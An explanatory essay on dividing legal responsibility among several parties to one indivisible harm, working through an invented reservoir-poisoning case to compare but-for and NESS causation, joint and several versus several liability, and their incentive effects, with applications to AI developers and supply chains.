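# Apportioning responsibility among many contributors to one catastrophe

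## What has to be decided when many parties cause one disaster?

Apportioning responsibility means dividing blame, cost or duty among several parties who contributed to the same harm. Courts have long done this in cases involving leaking pipelines, careless hunters and dangerous drugs. Economists study it because how costs are divided affects how much care people take to prevent harm. Moral philosophers study it because ordinary ideas of blame are hard to apply when no one person's act determined the outcome. The same problem arises with carbon emissions, failures of large engineering projects, and artificial intelligence, where many companies may contribute to a single system.

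Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. An invented case makes the terms easier to follow.

### Three firms and a reservoir

Firms A, B and C each release a poison into the reservoir that supplies a town. A releases 50 units, B 30 and C 20. Below a total of 60 units, the poison does no harm. At 60 units or more, the town suffers a single loss of $120 million, which further poison does not increase. Each firm acts independently, and everyone agrees on the figures. A variant changes only the amounts, to 40, 30 and 30 units.

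| | A | B | C | Total | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Variant | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the main case, only A's release passes. Without it, the reservoir would hold 50 units and the town would be safe, while removing only B's release or only C's would not prevent the loss. So A looks like the only cause, although A's 50 units alone would have harmed nobody.

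In the variant, no firm passes the test, because at least 60 units would remain without any one of them, and that is still enough to cause the harm. Such a harm is overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even if any one contributor had stayed out. Each firm can truthfully tell the town that its poison made no difference. If the town accepts all three answers, $120 million of damage has no cause, even though every unit of the poison came from those three firms. Some legal scholars reply with the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Even a good answer about causation doesn't settle who should pay or how much.

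The town's loss is also indivisible, meaning that nobody can split it into parts that different firms caused. It would be divisible if each unit of poison did $1.2 million of damage regardless of how much else was present. A would then have caused $60 million of the loss, B $36 million and C $24 million, and the town could bill each firm for the damage it caused.

In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952), the owner of a small lake alleged that two companies' pipelines had broken at about the same time and that salt water from both had killed his fish. Under the earlier Texas rule, each independent wrongdoer was liable only for the part of the damage it had caused. The owner could not prove how much damage each company had caused, so he stood to recover nothing from either. The Texas Supreme Court overturned that rule for indivisible injuries, which it defined as those that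 cannot be apportioned among the wrongdoers with reasonable certainty. One company's water had also killed trees and grass before it reached the lake. That damage was divisible, so only that company could be held liable for it.

The Texas definition depends on what can be proved, and the court accepted that an injury like this might be divisible in theory. The reservoir is a harder case because no measurement, however exact, would find C's portion of the $120 million. It also differs from the lake because no firm released enough to do any damage on its own, whereas a dissenting judge in the lake case read the owner's claim as saying that either company's salt water would have been enough to do all the damage.

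### Five questions

"Who is responsible for the reservoir?" can mean any of the following:

1. Who was a cause of the loss?
2. Who was at fault?
3. Who owes the victims, and how much can they collect from each?
4. How do the payers divide the bill among themselves?
5. Who must repair the damage, or prevent the next disaster?

A party can easily be careless without having caused the harm. CALI's *Negligence*, part of an American casebook, includes the case of Gary Garrison, who fell from the upper to the lower level of a county rubbish station in Oregon. He sued the county, partly for not putting up a warning sign. But Garrison already knew about the drop and had discussed it with his wife, so in 2002 the Oregon Supreme Court held that the missing sign had not caused his fall, even if the county was careless not to put one up. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes the same problem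 for AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped safety tests must also show that the tests would have prevented the injury, although courts often ease that burden when the carelessness is plain.

Once an act is proved to be a factual cause of an injury, a court must still decide whether liability should follow. CALI distinguishes factual cause from this second question, called "proximate cause", which is a judgement of policy despite its name.

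A person can also owe compensation for harm he did not cause. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a companion, and a pellet entered his eye. The pellet could have come from only one gun, but nobody could show which. The California Supreme Court upheld judgment against both men, so one of them owed money for an injury he had not caused. That result makes sense as a rule for compensating victims, but very little sense as a finding about who caused the injury.

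The amount victims can collect from a party may differ from the amount that party finally bears. A court might let the town recover all $120 million from A and leave A to pursue B and C for whatever it paid beyond its own share, a claim called contribution. The town may care only about recovering its money, and not about how A, B and C divide the loss. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that condenses American case law into organised rules, treats liability to the victim of an indivisible harm and contribution among the payers under separate headings.

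The duty to repair or prevent harm can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If only the town's waterworks can shut the intake, it should do so, whoever poisoned the water. Philosophers call this kind of duty remedial responsibility.

Surveys of opinion about AI tend to mix these matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate seven kinds of actor, from 1 to 5, on responsibility for addressing 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received about the same. Members of the public who are exposed to the risks mostly received 2 to 3. But the survey's definition of responsibility combined an obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a causal part in the harm. A regulator may therefore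 have scored high because of its powers, and a developer because it helped create the danger. The ratings are decent evidence of whom experts expect to act, but they can't be used to calculate shares of blame or damages.

### Fault, strict liability and the purpose of payment

Tort law has two main standards for deciding when someone who caused a harm must pay. Under fault-based liability, usually negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose blasting hits you with rubble and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand.

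van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, list what American courts consider before they extend this treatment to a new activity. The factors include how large the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how much social value the activity has and how common it is. Courts rarely add to the list. Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because a developer that had to pay for every harm might withhold models whose benefits go largely to other people.

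At the reservoir, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters if no inspection could have found C's leak. C would then not be liable in negligence. The town could still pursue C under strict liability, but it would have to answer C's argument that the loss would have happened anyway.

Payment can serve different purposes. Compensation restores the victims as far as money can, and the town is equally well off whether A, all three firms or an insurer pays. Deterrence gives people a reason to avoid harm, so it depends heavily on who pays. If A always pays the whole bill, B and C have little financial reason to fit better valves. A fine paid to the national treasury may deter all three firms but leave the town with nothing.

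Many lawyers also treat justice between the wrongdoer and the person wronged as a purpose of liability in its own right. Ramakrishnan thinks this idea is at the core of tort law, but he largely sets it aside when he writes about AI. He argues that preventing something like a biological catastrophe may matter so much more than fairness between two litigants that fairness hardly affects the choice of rule. That is a plausible reason to choose a liability rule by its effects, but it gives no reason to think the rule will assign liability according to blame.

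### Who might contribute to an AI catastrophe

The nearest equivalents of firms A, B and C are rival frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer can contribute to a disaster without building the model that causes it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that one company's lax practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful.

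Other companies then adapt the models that developers release. They may retrain a model for a narrower job, remove its safeguards or build it into a product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes chains in which several such businesses work in sequence or side by side, and no one controls the whole chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what others will do with them. The businesses that use a model decide where to use it, but often have less technical skill than its developers.

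The European Union's AI Act names some of these positions, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the names to 1,901 AI incidents. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, the deployer uses it under its own authority, and an upstream provider supplies the component that failed or led to the harm. One company can hold two positions, as when a social media platform runs its own chatbot in public.

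Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computing power, and investors supply the money. Some partners may do more. Ramakrishnan cites a lawsuit over a killing. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. In a related suit, over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI released the model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. These are allegations, but they show how employees can be among both the people who built a system and the people who tried to delay it.

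Users range from someone who gives an innocent instruction to an attacker who wants a weapon. Governments may contribute by what they allow or fail to inspect, and by racing one another for an advantage in AI.

The reservoir is simpler than this in one important respect, because its three firms add the same substance in amounts that anyone can count. A chip, a loan, a missed inspection and a stolen password have no common unit. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) lists the question of who contributed how much among the open gaps in AI accountability. In The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Geistfeld, one of the two legal scholars drafting the American Law Institute's principles on AI liability, calls responsibility along the supply chain a hard question. It can also be difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because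 companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### One irreversible event

Rules for sharing losses work best on accidents that recur. Car crashes and appliance faults happen often enough for insurers to estimate each party's risk and for courts to learn from past cases. If a court sets a firm's share too high after one spill and too low after the next, the errors may roughly cancel over fifty spills. A firm that pays for one accident also has a reason to prevent another.

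A single irreversible catastrophe may have no earlier cases to estimate from, and there may be no later case in which to correct a mistake. Saeri and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, a sum several hundred times the damage at the reservoir. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability on such a scale because they think it unfair or socially undesirable, and that even without such limits, victims cannot collect more than a company has.

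Ramakrishnan gives an example of how limited assets weaken deterrence. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the second carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is more profitable. If the developer has $500 billion, it loses everything under strict liability in either disaster. Its expected loss is therefore $5 billion either way, and liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, since the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care and owes nothing. That works only if the developer expects a functioning court after the disaster and a jury able to recognise the extra care.

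Money paid afterwards also does less for the victims. A town can use compensation to buy clean water and treat the sick, but no payment restores a million lives. If nobody can repair the harm, the duty to put things right can achieve little after the event, so most of its benefit has to come from somebody acting beforehand.

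## Is a party a cause if the disaster would have happened without it?

A jury applies the but-for test by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly and everything else had stayed the same. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, uses the example of a steam train whose spark starts a fire. If the railway's fault was to run the train at all in dangerous weather, the jury imagines no train. If the fault was to run it without a spark arrester, the jury imagines the same train with an arrester and decides whether it would have caught that spark. That decision is easy if arresters stop 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they stop 70%.

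The test often works well even when a harm has several possible causes, as in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Laura Doull died of a rare disease linked to blood clots in her lungs. A jury found that a nurse practitioner had carelessly missed the clots four years earlier, but that the mistake had not caused the death. A defence expert had testified that the clots were already chronic, so an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. Doull's family argued that the but-for test was wrong for a case with several possible causes, but the court replied that a harm can have any number of but-for causes. If the reservoir became poisonous only at 85 units, all three firms would be but-for causes, because without any one of them it would hold 80 units or fewer.

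Counting a party as a cause only if the disaster would not have happened without it creates problems when there is more than enough of something harmful. In the standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, so neither fire counts as a cause. Likewise, none of the three firms in the reservoir variant counts as a cause. In the main case, A counts as a cause, but B and C do not.

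Lawyers have tried several repairs, all of which Wright and Puppe (2016) reject in *Causation*. One is to describe the harm in more detail, for example as "destruction by two fires", which makes both fires necessary to it. But then anything, such as the victim's hat, can become a cause if someone writes it into the description. Another is to imagine removing all the suspects together. Without A, B and C the town is safe, so the group was a cause. But by the same reasoning, so was the group of A, B, C and a fourth firm that released only clean water. Many courts accept as a cause any act that would have been enough on its own. That works for the fires but not for the reservoir, where no firm released 60 units.

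### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions. A house burns down because of a flame, oxygen, fuel, wind and the absence of rain. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied this idea to particular events in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The philosopher John Mackie published a similar analysis in 1965, under the name INUS, and often gets the credit. Wright and Puppe think he shouldn't, because he applied it only to general causal laws and kept the but-for test for individual events.

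The American law professor Richard Wright gave the NESS test its name and usual form in 1985. He replied to critics in 2011 by specifying more exactly what kind of sufficiency he meant. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) claims that academics generally accept NESS and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though this is the inventor's own estimate.

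The test has three steps:

1. List the conditions that actually existed.
2. Pick out a group of them that was enough to produce the harm.
3. Remove the party's act from the group. If the rest is no longer enough, the party was a cause.

A party needs only one such group. It doesn't matter that some other group would have been enough without it.

| Group | Main case | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 units, enough | 70 units, enough |
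| A and C | 70 units, enough | 70 units, enough |
| B and C | 50 units, not enough | 60 units, enough |

In the main case, A and B together released 80 units. Neither firm's release alone reached 60, so both are causes. A and C together released 70, so C is also a cause by the same reasoning. In the variant, every pair of firms reaches 60, so all three are causes, although none passes the but-for test.

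C can still object that the town would have lost $120 million even without C's poison. Wright and Puppe treat this as an argument about liability, not causation. The law sometimes excuses a party that caused an injury if the victim would almost certainly have suffered the same injury anyway from something for which nobody was legally responsible. C might owe nothing if 60 units of the same poison had also seeped out of the rock, but it can't rely in the same way on poison for which A and B are responsible.

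### How courts have received it

Long before the NESS test was named, American courts asked whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Jeremiah Smith had proposed the phrase in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1911–12 to decide how far liability should extend. Weigand (2019) points out in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* that Smith did not dispute the but-for test for factual cause. A Minnesota court applied the phrase to two merging fires in 1920. The American Law Institute then wrote it into its first two Restatements, the published summaries of American tort law, as a requirement in all negligence cases.

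Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, complains that the phrase "substantial factor" merged factual cause with the policy question of proximate cause. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court thought the phrase could mislead juries into excusing a necessary cause that looked minor, or condemning somebody whose serious carelessness made no difference.

The Institute dropped the phrase from its Third Restatement. As Stapleton recounts in *Factual Causation* (2010), it also put factual cause and the limits of liability into separate chapters. Section 26 keeps the but-for test as the general rule, and section 27 makes an exception for acts that were each sufficient alone to cause the harm. Comment f, an official comment on section 27, extends the exception to an act that was insufficient alone but was needed to complete a group of acts that was sufficient. This is in substance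 the NESS test, and all three reservoir firms would qualify as causes under it.

Section 36 excuses a party whose contribution to an overdetermined harm was trivial. Suppose a fourth firm, D, spilled one unit. If each firm's release must be counted whole, D is not a cause, because no combination of the other firms' releases totals 59 units, one short of the threshold. If part of a release can be counted, D is as much a cause as A, because 59 of the other firms' 100 units would reach the threshold only with D's one. Section 36 allows a court to excuse D without deciding which way of counting is right.

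In *Doull*, the Massachusetts court followed the Restatement and told trial judges to stop using "substantial factor", even for merging fires. When a case needs the exception to the but-for standard, the judge should give the jury the example of two campers who each neglect a campfire. But the instruction covers only causes that were each enough alone, and the court treated the Restatement's "causal sets" as an optional aid to thinking that left the but-for standard unchanged. Read literally, the opinion recognizes no causes in a case where no contributor was necessary or enough alone.

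The court kept the old phrase for asbestos and other toxic substances because it is difficult to prove which exposures were necessary. This exception might help the town, but the court's reason for it doesn't apply in the variant, where everyone knows that none of the contributions was necessary. Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Premises Liability* (2024), now repeats *Doull*'s but-for rule.

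The United States Supreme Court faced something closer to the variant in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A victim of child sexual abuse suffered further harm from knowing that a great many people had images of it. Her harm would have been much the same if any one possessor had not had them. The Court wrote that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome "cannot in a strict sense be said to have caused" it, and described looser tests of causation as a kind of legal fiction. It still treated each possessor as a cause, reasoning that tort law sometimes needs such tests to serve its purposes. In *Burrage v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court required but-for causation but left room for exceptions.

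Wright and Puppe think the Court in *Paroline* used the NESS test but mixed it with the practice of treating contributors as a group. On their view, the possessors were in fact causes, so the Court did not need a legal fiction. The disagreement matters for blame, because a legal fiction gives no reason to think that the person who pays caused the harm.

### The poison and the axe

Suppose a woman drinks a lethal dose of poison that has no antidote, and someone beheads her with an axe before the poison takes effect. Only the beheading killed her, but the poisoner seems to pass the NESS test because the dose was enough to guarantee her death. Lawyers call it pre-emption when one process produces the harm before another can.

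Wright replies by distinguishing a condition that guarantees a result from one that belongs to a completed causal process. Death by poisoning requires a series of changes in the body, which the axe attack interrupted. Every condition for death by bleeding was present, so the person with the axe was a cause and the poisoner was not.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, think NESS has advantages over the but-for test but suspect this reply is circular. Wright set out to explain causation in terms of sufficiency. If he needs a special causal kind of sufficiency, the explanation seems to assume what it was meant to explain. Wright answers that causal laws come from observation and experiment, and that they run in one direction, from conditions to result. A toxicologist can teach a jury how a poison kills even if the jurors have no theory of causation. The circularity is therefore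 a problem for philosophers who want to define causation in other terms, but much less of a problem for courts.

Their worry about chance is harder to dismiss. They doubt that NESS can work unless the same conditions always produce the same result. If 60 units or more gave the town only a 90% chance of harm, no combination of releases would strictly have been enough. Some hidden condition, such as water temperature, might make up the difference, but then nobody could list the full set of conditions.

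Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, takes causal laws as given and writes them as equations, each of which determines the value of one variable from the values of others. The reservoir example needs only one equation, which says that the town suffers the loss if the three releases total at least 60. An act is a direct cause if, together with some other conditions that actually existed, it guarantees the result whatever else varies, and those conditions would not guarantee the result without it. An act is an indirect cause if it leads to the harm through a chain of direct causes.

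Writing the NESS test this way reveals a flaw. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Under NESS, Suzy's throw correctly counts as a cause. But if she had not thrown, her failure to throw would have counted as a cause of the breakage, because it let Billy's rock hit the bottle. Beckers therefore adds the condition that an act counts as a cause only if the party had an alternative that would not have led to the same harm by the same route or part of it. The reservoir firms all meet this condition, since a firm that releases nothing doesn't help to poison the town by any route.

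### Labels that nobody reads

Fischer describes a manufacturer that leaves a necessary instruction off a label and a user who fails to read the label. A bystander is hurt because nobody followed the instruction. Neither the manufacturer nor the user is a cause under the but-for test, because the user would not have seen the instruction if it had been printed and would not have found it by reading the label as it was. The same thing could happen if an AI developer failed to warn of a fault and the business using the model would have ignored the warning.

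The Massachusetts court, following the Restatement, says that harms with several sufficient causes are exceedingly rare. Fischer thinks that cases like the one about the label are very common and that courts often fail to recognise them. If he is right, the exception matters far more than one would expect from the example of the two fires.

According to Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, an omission usually contributes to harm by letting a protective process fail. The label could protect the bystander only if the manufacturer printed the instruction and the user read it. The manufacturer didn't print it and the user didn't read the label, and either failure was enough to prevent the protection. On Beckers' version of NESS, both are causes. One could object that the process had already failed at the printing stage, before the user had anything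 to read, which would make the manufacturer the only cause. Whether that objection succeeds depends on whether the order of the steps matters, which the three-step test alone doesn't settle.

### Keeping the but-for test

Stapleton would extend the but-for test instead of replacing it. As Wright and Puppe describe her method, one sets aside whatever kept an act from being necessary and then asks the but-for question. With B set aside in the main case, the 70 units from A and C together would poison the town but A's 50 alone would not, so C is a cause.

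In the reservoir case, this method gives the same answers as NESS. Wright and Puppe object that it works only for someone who already knows which rival conditions to set aside. If the axe is set aside, the poison becomes necessary for the death. Stapleton avoids that result by describing the death more specifically, including its time and manner, but Wright and Puppe think this brings back the problem of the hat.

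Weigand, who later represented the defendants in *Doull*, wants less change than that. He admits that some cases strain the but-for test but thinks courts can handle them through rules about people who act together or at the same time. He mainly objects that courts use "substantial factor" in place of the but-for test whenever a harm has several possible causes. He thinks comment f adds to the problem because it can make a party liable for an act that was neither necessary nor sufficient. He argues that no moral or social policy justifies making someone pay for a harm he did not cause.

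That argument assumes that only but-for causes are causes, which is the point in dispute. His fear that the test will count almost anyone as a cause is a serious objection to counting D, which contributed a single unit, but a much weaker objection to counting the three firms in the variant, each of which supplied at least half the dose needed to do the harm.

### Who is in, but not how much

The NESS test determines only whether a party is a cause. A released 50 units and C released 20, and the test counts both as causes, but it doesn't indicate that A should pay more.

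The test also depends on figures that a real dispute may lack. If we again treat each firm's release as a single item, C would be a cause at a threshold of 70 units, because A and C together reach 70. At 71 it would not be, because A and C would fall short and A and B would reach the threshold without C. At 81 C would again be a cause, because the harm would require all three firms' releases. If toxicologists can say only that the threshold lies somewhere between 60 and 90, the town can't use NESS to determine whether C was a cause.

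The same difficulty arises when contributions are unknown. A court could not have used the NESS test to identify which hunter caused the injury in *Summers v. Tice*, because nobody knew whose shot belonged to the set of conditions sufficient for it.

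## Should each party owe the whole loss or only its share?

Suppose a court holds A, B and C liable for the town's $120 million loss and gives each a share in proportion to the poison it released. A's share is $60 million, B's $36 million and C's $24 million. The town should recover everything if all three firms can pay, but A is bankrupt and has nothing left, so someone else must bear its $60 million.

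Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each firm owes the town only its share. The town collects $36 million from B and $24 million from C, and loses the remaining $60 million.

Under joint and several liability, each firm owes the whole loss, although the town can't collect more than $120 million in total. The town can make B pay the full amount, and B can then claim contribution from C. Since A can pay nothing, B and C divide the loss in the ratio of their shares, 36 to 24, so B bears $72 million and C bears $48 million.

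These final figures depend on the rules for contribution. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) notes that some legal systems divide the bill equally instead, in which case B and C would bear $60 million each. Without any right of contribution, B would bear all $120 million only because the town chose to sue it.

### Hybrid rules

The American Law Institute lists five "tracks" in its Restatement on apportionment. Two are the rules above, and the other three are compromises between them.

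Under joint and several liability with reallocation, the court spreads an insolvent party's share over the other responsible parties, including a careless victim. If the town did nothing wrong, the result is the same as under ordinary joint and several liability. But suppose its waterworks ignored an alarm, and the court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the town, 40% to A, 24% to B and 16% to C. A is bankrupt, so its $48 million share goes unpaid. Under the ordinary rule, B and C would cover all of that, and the town would bear only its own $24 million. With reallocation, the town also bears $16 million of A's share, for a total of $40 million.

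Another compromise makes a party liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility reaches a threshold. With a 50% threshold, only A is liable for the whole loss, and A can't pay. With a 25% threshold, B is also liable for the whole loss, while C still owes only its share. The town can then collect $24 million from C and the other $96 million from B, so B pays four times as much as C although it released only one and a half times as much poison.

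The last compromise depends on the type of damage. Typically, liability is joint and several for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only several for pain and suffering. If $80 million of the town's loss is economic and $40 million is pain and suffering, B and C must cover all of the $80 million, but the town cannot recover A's half of the $40 million.

With A bankrupt and the town blameless, the rules produce these results, in millions of dollars:

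| Rule | B bears | C bears | Town loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Joint and several, with or without reallocation | 72 | 48 | 0 |
| Threshold of 50% | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Threshold of 25% | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| By type of damage | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Joint and several liability was the traditional rule in American courts, but most states have restricted or abolished it. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) dates most of these reforms to 1985–1992. A fault threshold of 50% was common, though Hawaii and Illinois chose 25%, and Minnesota began at 15% before moving to 50% in 2004. Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Washington at first abolished the rule only for cases in which the victim was partly responsible.

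Texas, whose Supreme Court had ruled for the lake owner in 1952, raised its threshold for owing the whole loss from 10% to 50% in 1995. It kept a 15% threshold for toxic substances until 2003, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list compiled by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such changes. The town could have collected its whole loss from B or C under the 15% threshold, but would lose $60 million under the 50% threshold.

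### Which rule makes firms more careful?

In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner studied how these rules affect care under negligence. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) gives a version of their main result. If courts set the standard of care correctly and can see whether each party met it, how damages are divided among careless parties does not affect how much care the parties take.

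Suppose B and C can each save $10 million by leaving out a safety valve. The expected damage is $15 million if one firm does so and $30 million if both do. If only C leaves out its valve, C owes the full $15 million, which is more than it saved. If both leave out their valves, they save $20 million in total and owe $30 million. However the court divides that bill, at least one firm owes more than the $10 million it saved, so that firm would rather fit its valve. The other would then owe $15 million alone, so it fits one too.

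Several liability can undo this result. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a court that divides damage by quantity, even when one firm was careful. If the court attributes half of the $15 million to B, which owes nothing because it took care, C pays only $7.5 million. C saves $10 million by leaving out the valve, so it leaves it out. But a court could divide the loss only among firms that were at fault, and C would then owe everything under either rule. Carvell and colleagues make that assumption, and in their model both rules lead to the right amount of care as long as courts can observe how careful each firm was.

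The assumption that courts can observe care implies that nobody is ever negligent, yet courts see many cases with several careless defendants. Landes and Posner thought that a more realistic model would not change their conclusion that a rule without contribution deters carelessness just as well as a rule with it. But Golding shows that when the parties know more than the court, contribution can lead to better care because the court can adjust the shares.

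Strict liability creates a different problem, which Kornhauser and Revesz analysed in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989). They assume that each extra unit of waste does more damage than the one before. Suppose the damage, in thousands of dollars, equals the square of the total tonnes dumped. Two firms that dump 10 tonnes each cause $400,000 of damage and pay $200,000 each. If one firm dumps an eleventh tonne, the damage rises by $41,000, but that firm pays only $31,000 of the increase and the other firm pays $10,000. Both firms therefore have a reason to dump too much, whether liability is several or joint and several, as long as both are solvent. Charging each firm for all the damage it adds would correct the incentive, but the firms would then pay more in total than the victim lost.

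The reservoir doesn't fit this pattern. Once it holds 60 units, more poison does no further harm but still increases the polluter's share. One more unit from A would raise its bill by about $600,000 without adding to the town's loss. The firm that releases the sixtieth unit adds $120 million of damage but pays only part of it.

Insolvency makes the choice between the rules matter under strict liability too. Suppose a firm dumps waste beside another that has no assets and takes no care. If the first firm is also careless, the damage is $120 million and its share is $60 million. If it spends $15 million on care, the damage falls to $60 million and its share to $15 million.

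The first firm has assets of $50 million. Under several liability, it will take care, because doing so costs it $30 million in all and carelessness would cost it its entire $50 million. Under joint and several liability, it would owe more than it has whether or not it took care, so it has no reason to spend the $15 million on care. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too.

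With assets of $200 million, the same firm would take care under either rule. But care would reduce its bill by $60 million under joint and several liability and by only $45 million under several liability, so the firm would be willing to spend more on care under the first rule. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule always deters better. Joint and several liability works well if at least one party is rich enough to pay for the disaster, but it can weaken deterrence if the richest party is only moderately rich. If the parties together can't pay for the disaster, no way of dividing the bill will fully compensate the victims.

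It also matters whether the solvent party could have controlled the others. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* reports that economists generally favour joint and several liability when one party is well placed to supervise the rest, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors. They are more inclined towards proportionate liability when the parties act independently. B had no way to inspect A's valves, so making B pay A's share does little to make A more careful.

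### What happened when states changed the rule

Carvell and colleagues tested the effect of the reforms on accidental deaths, using every death certificate filed in the United States from 1981 to 2004. They compared how death rates changed in states that restricted joint and several liability and in states that did not. They adjusted for each state's existing trend and for differences in income, unemployment, alcohol consumption and other factors. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. That left about 17 deaths per 100,000 people a year, from causes such as falls, drownings and fires.

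Death rates fell after the reforms, mainly among young children and the elderly, and the effect grew over time. The researchers found no significant change in death rates in the two years before a reform, which makes it less likely that the reforming states were already getting safer.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd earlier found no significant effect of these reforms on accidental deaths outside traffic. Carvell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to their own decisions to treat overdoses separately and to allow for state trends. Both decisions are reasonable, but a finding that depends on them is only moderately strong evidence.

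Studies of medical care have found similar effects. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found fewer Caesarean sections and fewer complications after the reforms. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which also found fewer preventable complications. One likely reason is that several liability moves more of the cost from the hospital, which usually pays under joint and several liability, to the doctor who makes the decisions.

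Several liability also encourages a rich defendant to show that other people were at fault, since this reduces its own share. Carvell and colleagues suggest that even people who could not pay damages may therefore take more care, to avoid the trouble of giving evidence and appearing in court.

All these studies concern frequent accidents, and they measure injuries, not whether victims received compensation. They give some reason to doubt that joint and several liability always makes people more careful. They are much weaker evidence about a disaster that no firm has experienced.

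### Going to trial or settling

The rule also affects how much a claim is worth before trial. Suppose a victim sues two solvent, equally responsible firms over a $100 loss and has a 50% chance of winning against each, ignoring legal costs. Under several liability, the victim can expect $25 from each firm, or $50 in total. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers the full $100 by winning against either firm. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of winning at least once is 75%, so the claim is worth $75.

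Kornhauser and Revesz show that this extra value can prevent a settlement. The victim would want $75 to drop the case, say $37.50 from each firm. But if one firm pays $37.50, only $62.50 of the claim remains. The other firm has a 50% chance of losing that amount, an expected cost of $31.25, so it would rather go to trial than pay $37.50. They show that no other pair of offers solves the problem.

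If the victim will either win against both firms or lose to both, however, a trial is worth only $50. The victim can do better by settling with one firm for $25 and the other for $37.50, so joint and several liability encourages settlement. If either firm has very little money, the two rules have about the same effect.

At the reservoir, the chances would be closely linked if the main dispute were whether the poison made people ill, because the answer would be the same for every firm. They would be more independent if the main dispute were whether each firm had maintained its own valves.

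### Who should bear the bankrupt firm's share?

The main argument for joint and several liability is that the town did nothing wrong. B and C did, at least if the court found them negligent, so it seems fairer for them rather than the town to bear the risk that A can't pay. The percentages don't refute this argument, because B's 30% measures its contribution relative to those of A and C and does not mean that B caused 30% of an indivisible loss.

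B can answer that it released less poison than A and had no control over A's finances. The Association of Municipalities of Ontario's *The Case for Joint and Several Liability Reform in Ontario* calls joint and several liability the "1% rule", because a council that is only 1% at fault may have to pay an entire judgment. The money would come partly from local taxpayers, who are as innocent as the victim. The argument for making B pay is also weaker under strict liability, where B can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

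Even when both defendants are solvent, joint and several liability can make the one less at fault pay a disproportionate share. Kornhauser and Revesz change their $100 example so that one firm is 25% at fault and the other 75%. If the victim's chances of winning against each firm remain independent, the first firm can expect to pay $31.25 and the second $43.75. The first firm is a third as much at fault but pays almost three-quarters as much, because the victim may win only against it and then collect the full $100.

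Whether the victim deserves the higher expected recovery depends on why the chance of winning is only 50%. If both firms are liable but this is hard to prove, joint and several liability brings their payments closer to the harm they did. If their liability is itself uncertain, the rule makes them pay too much on average.

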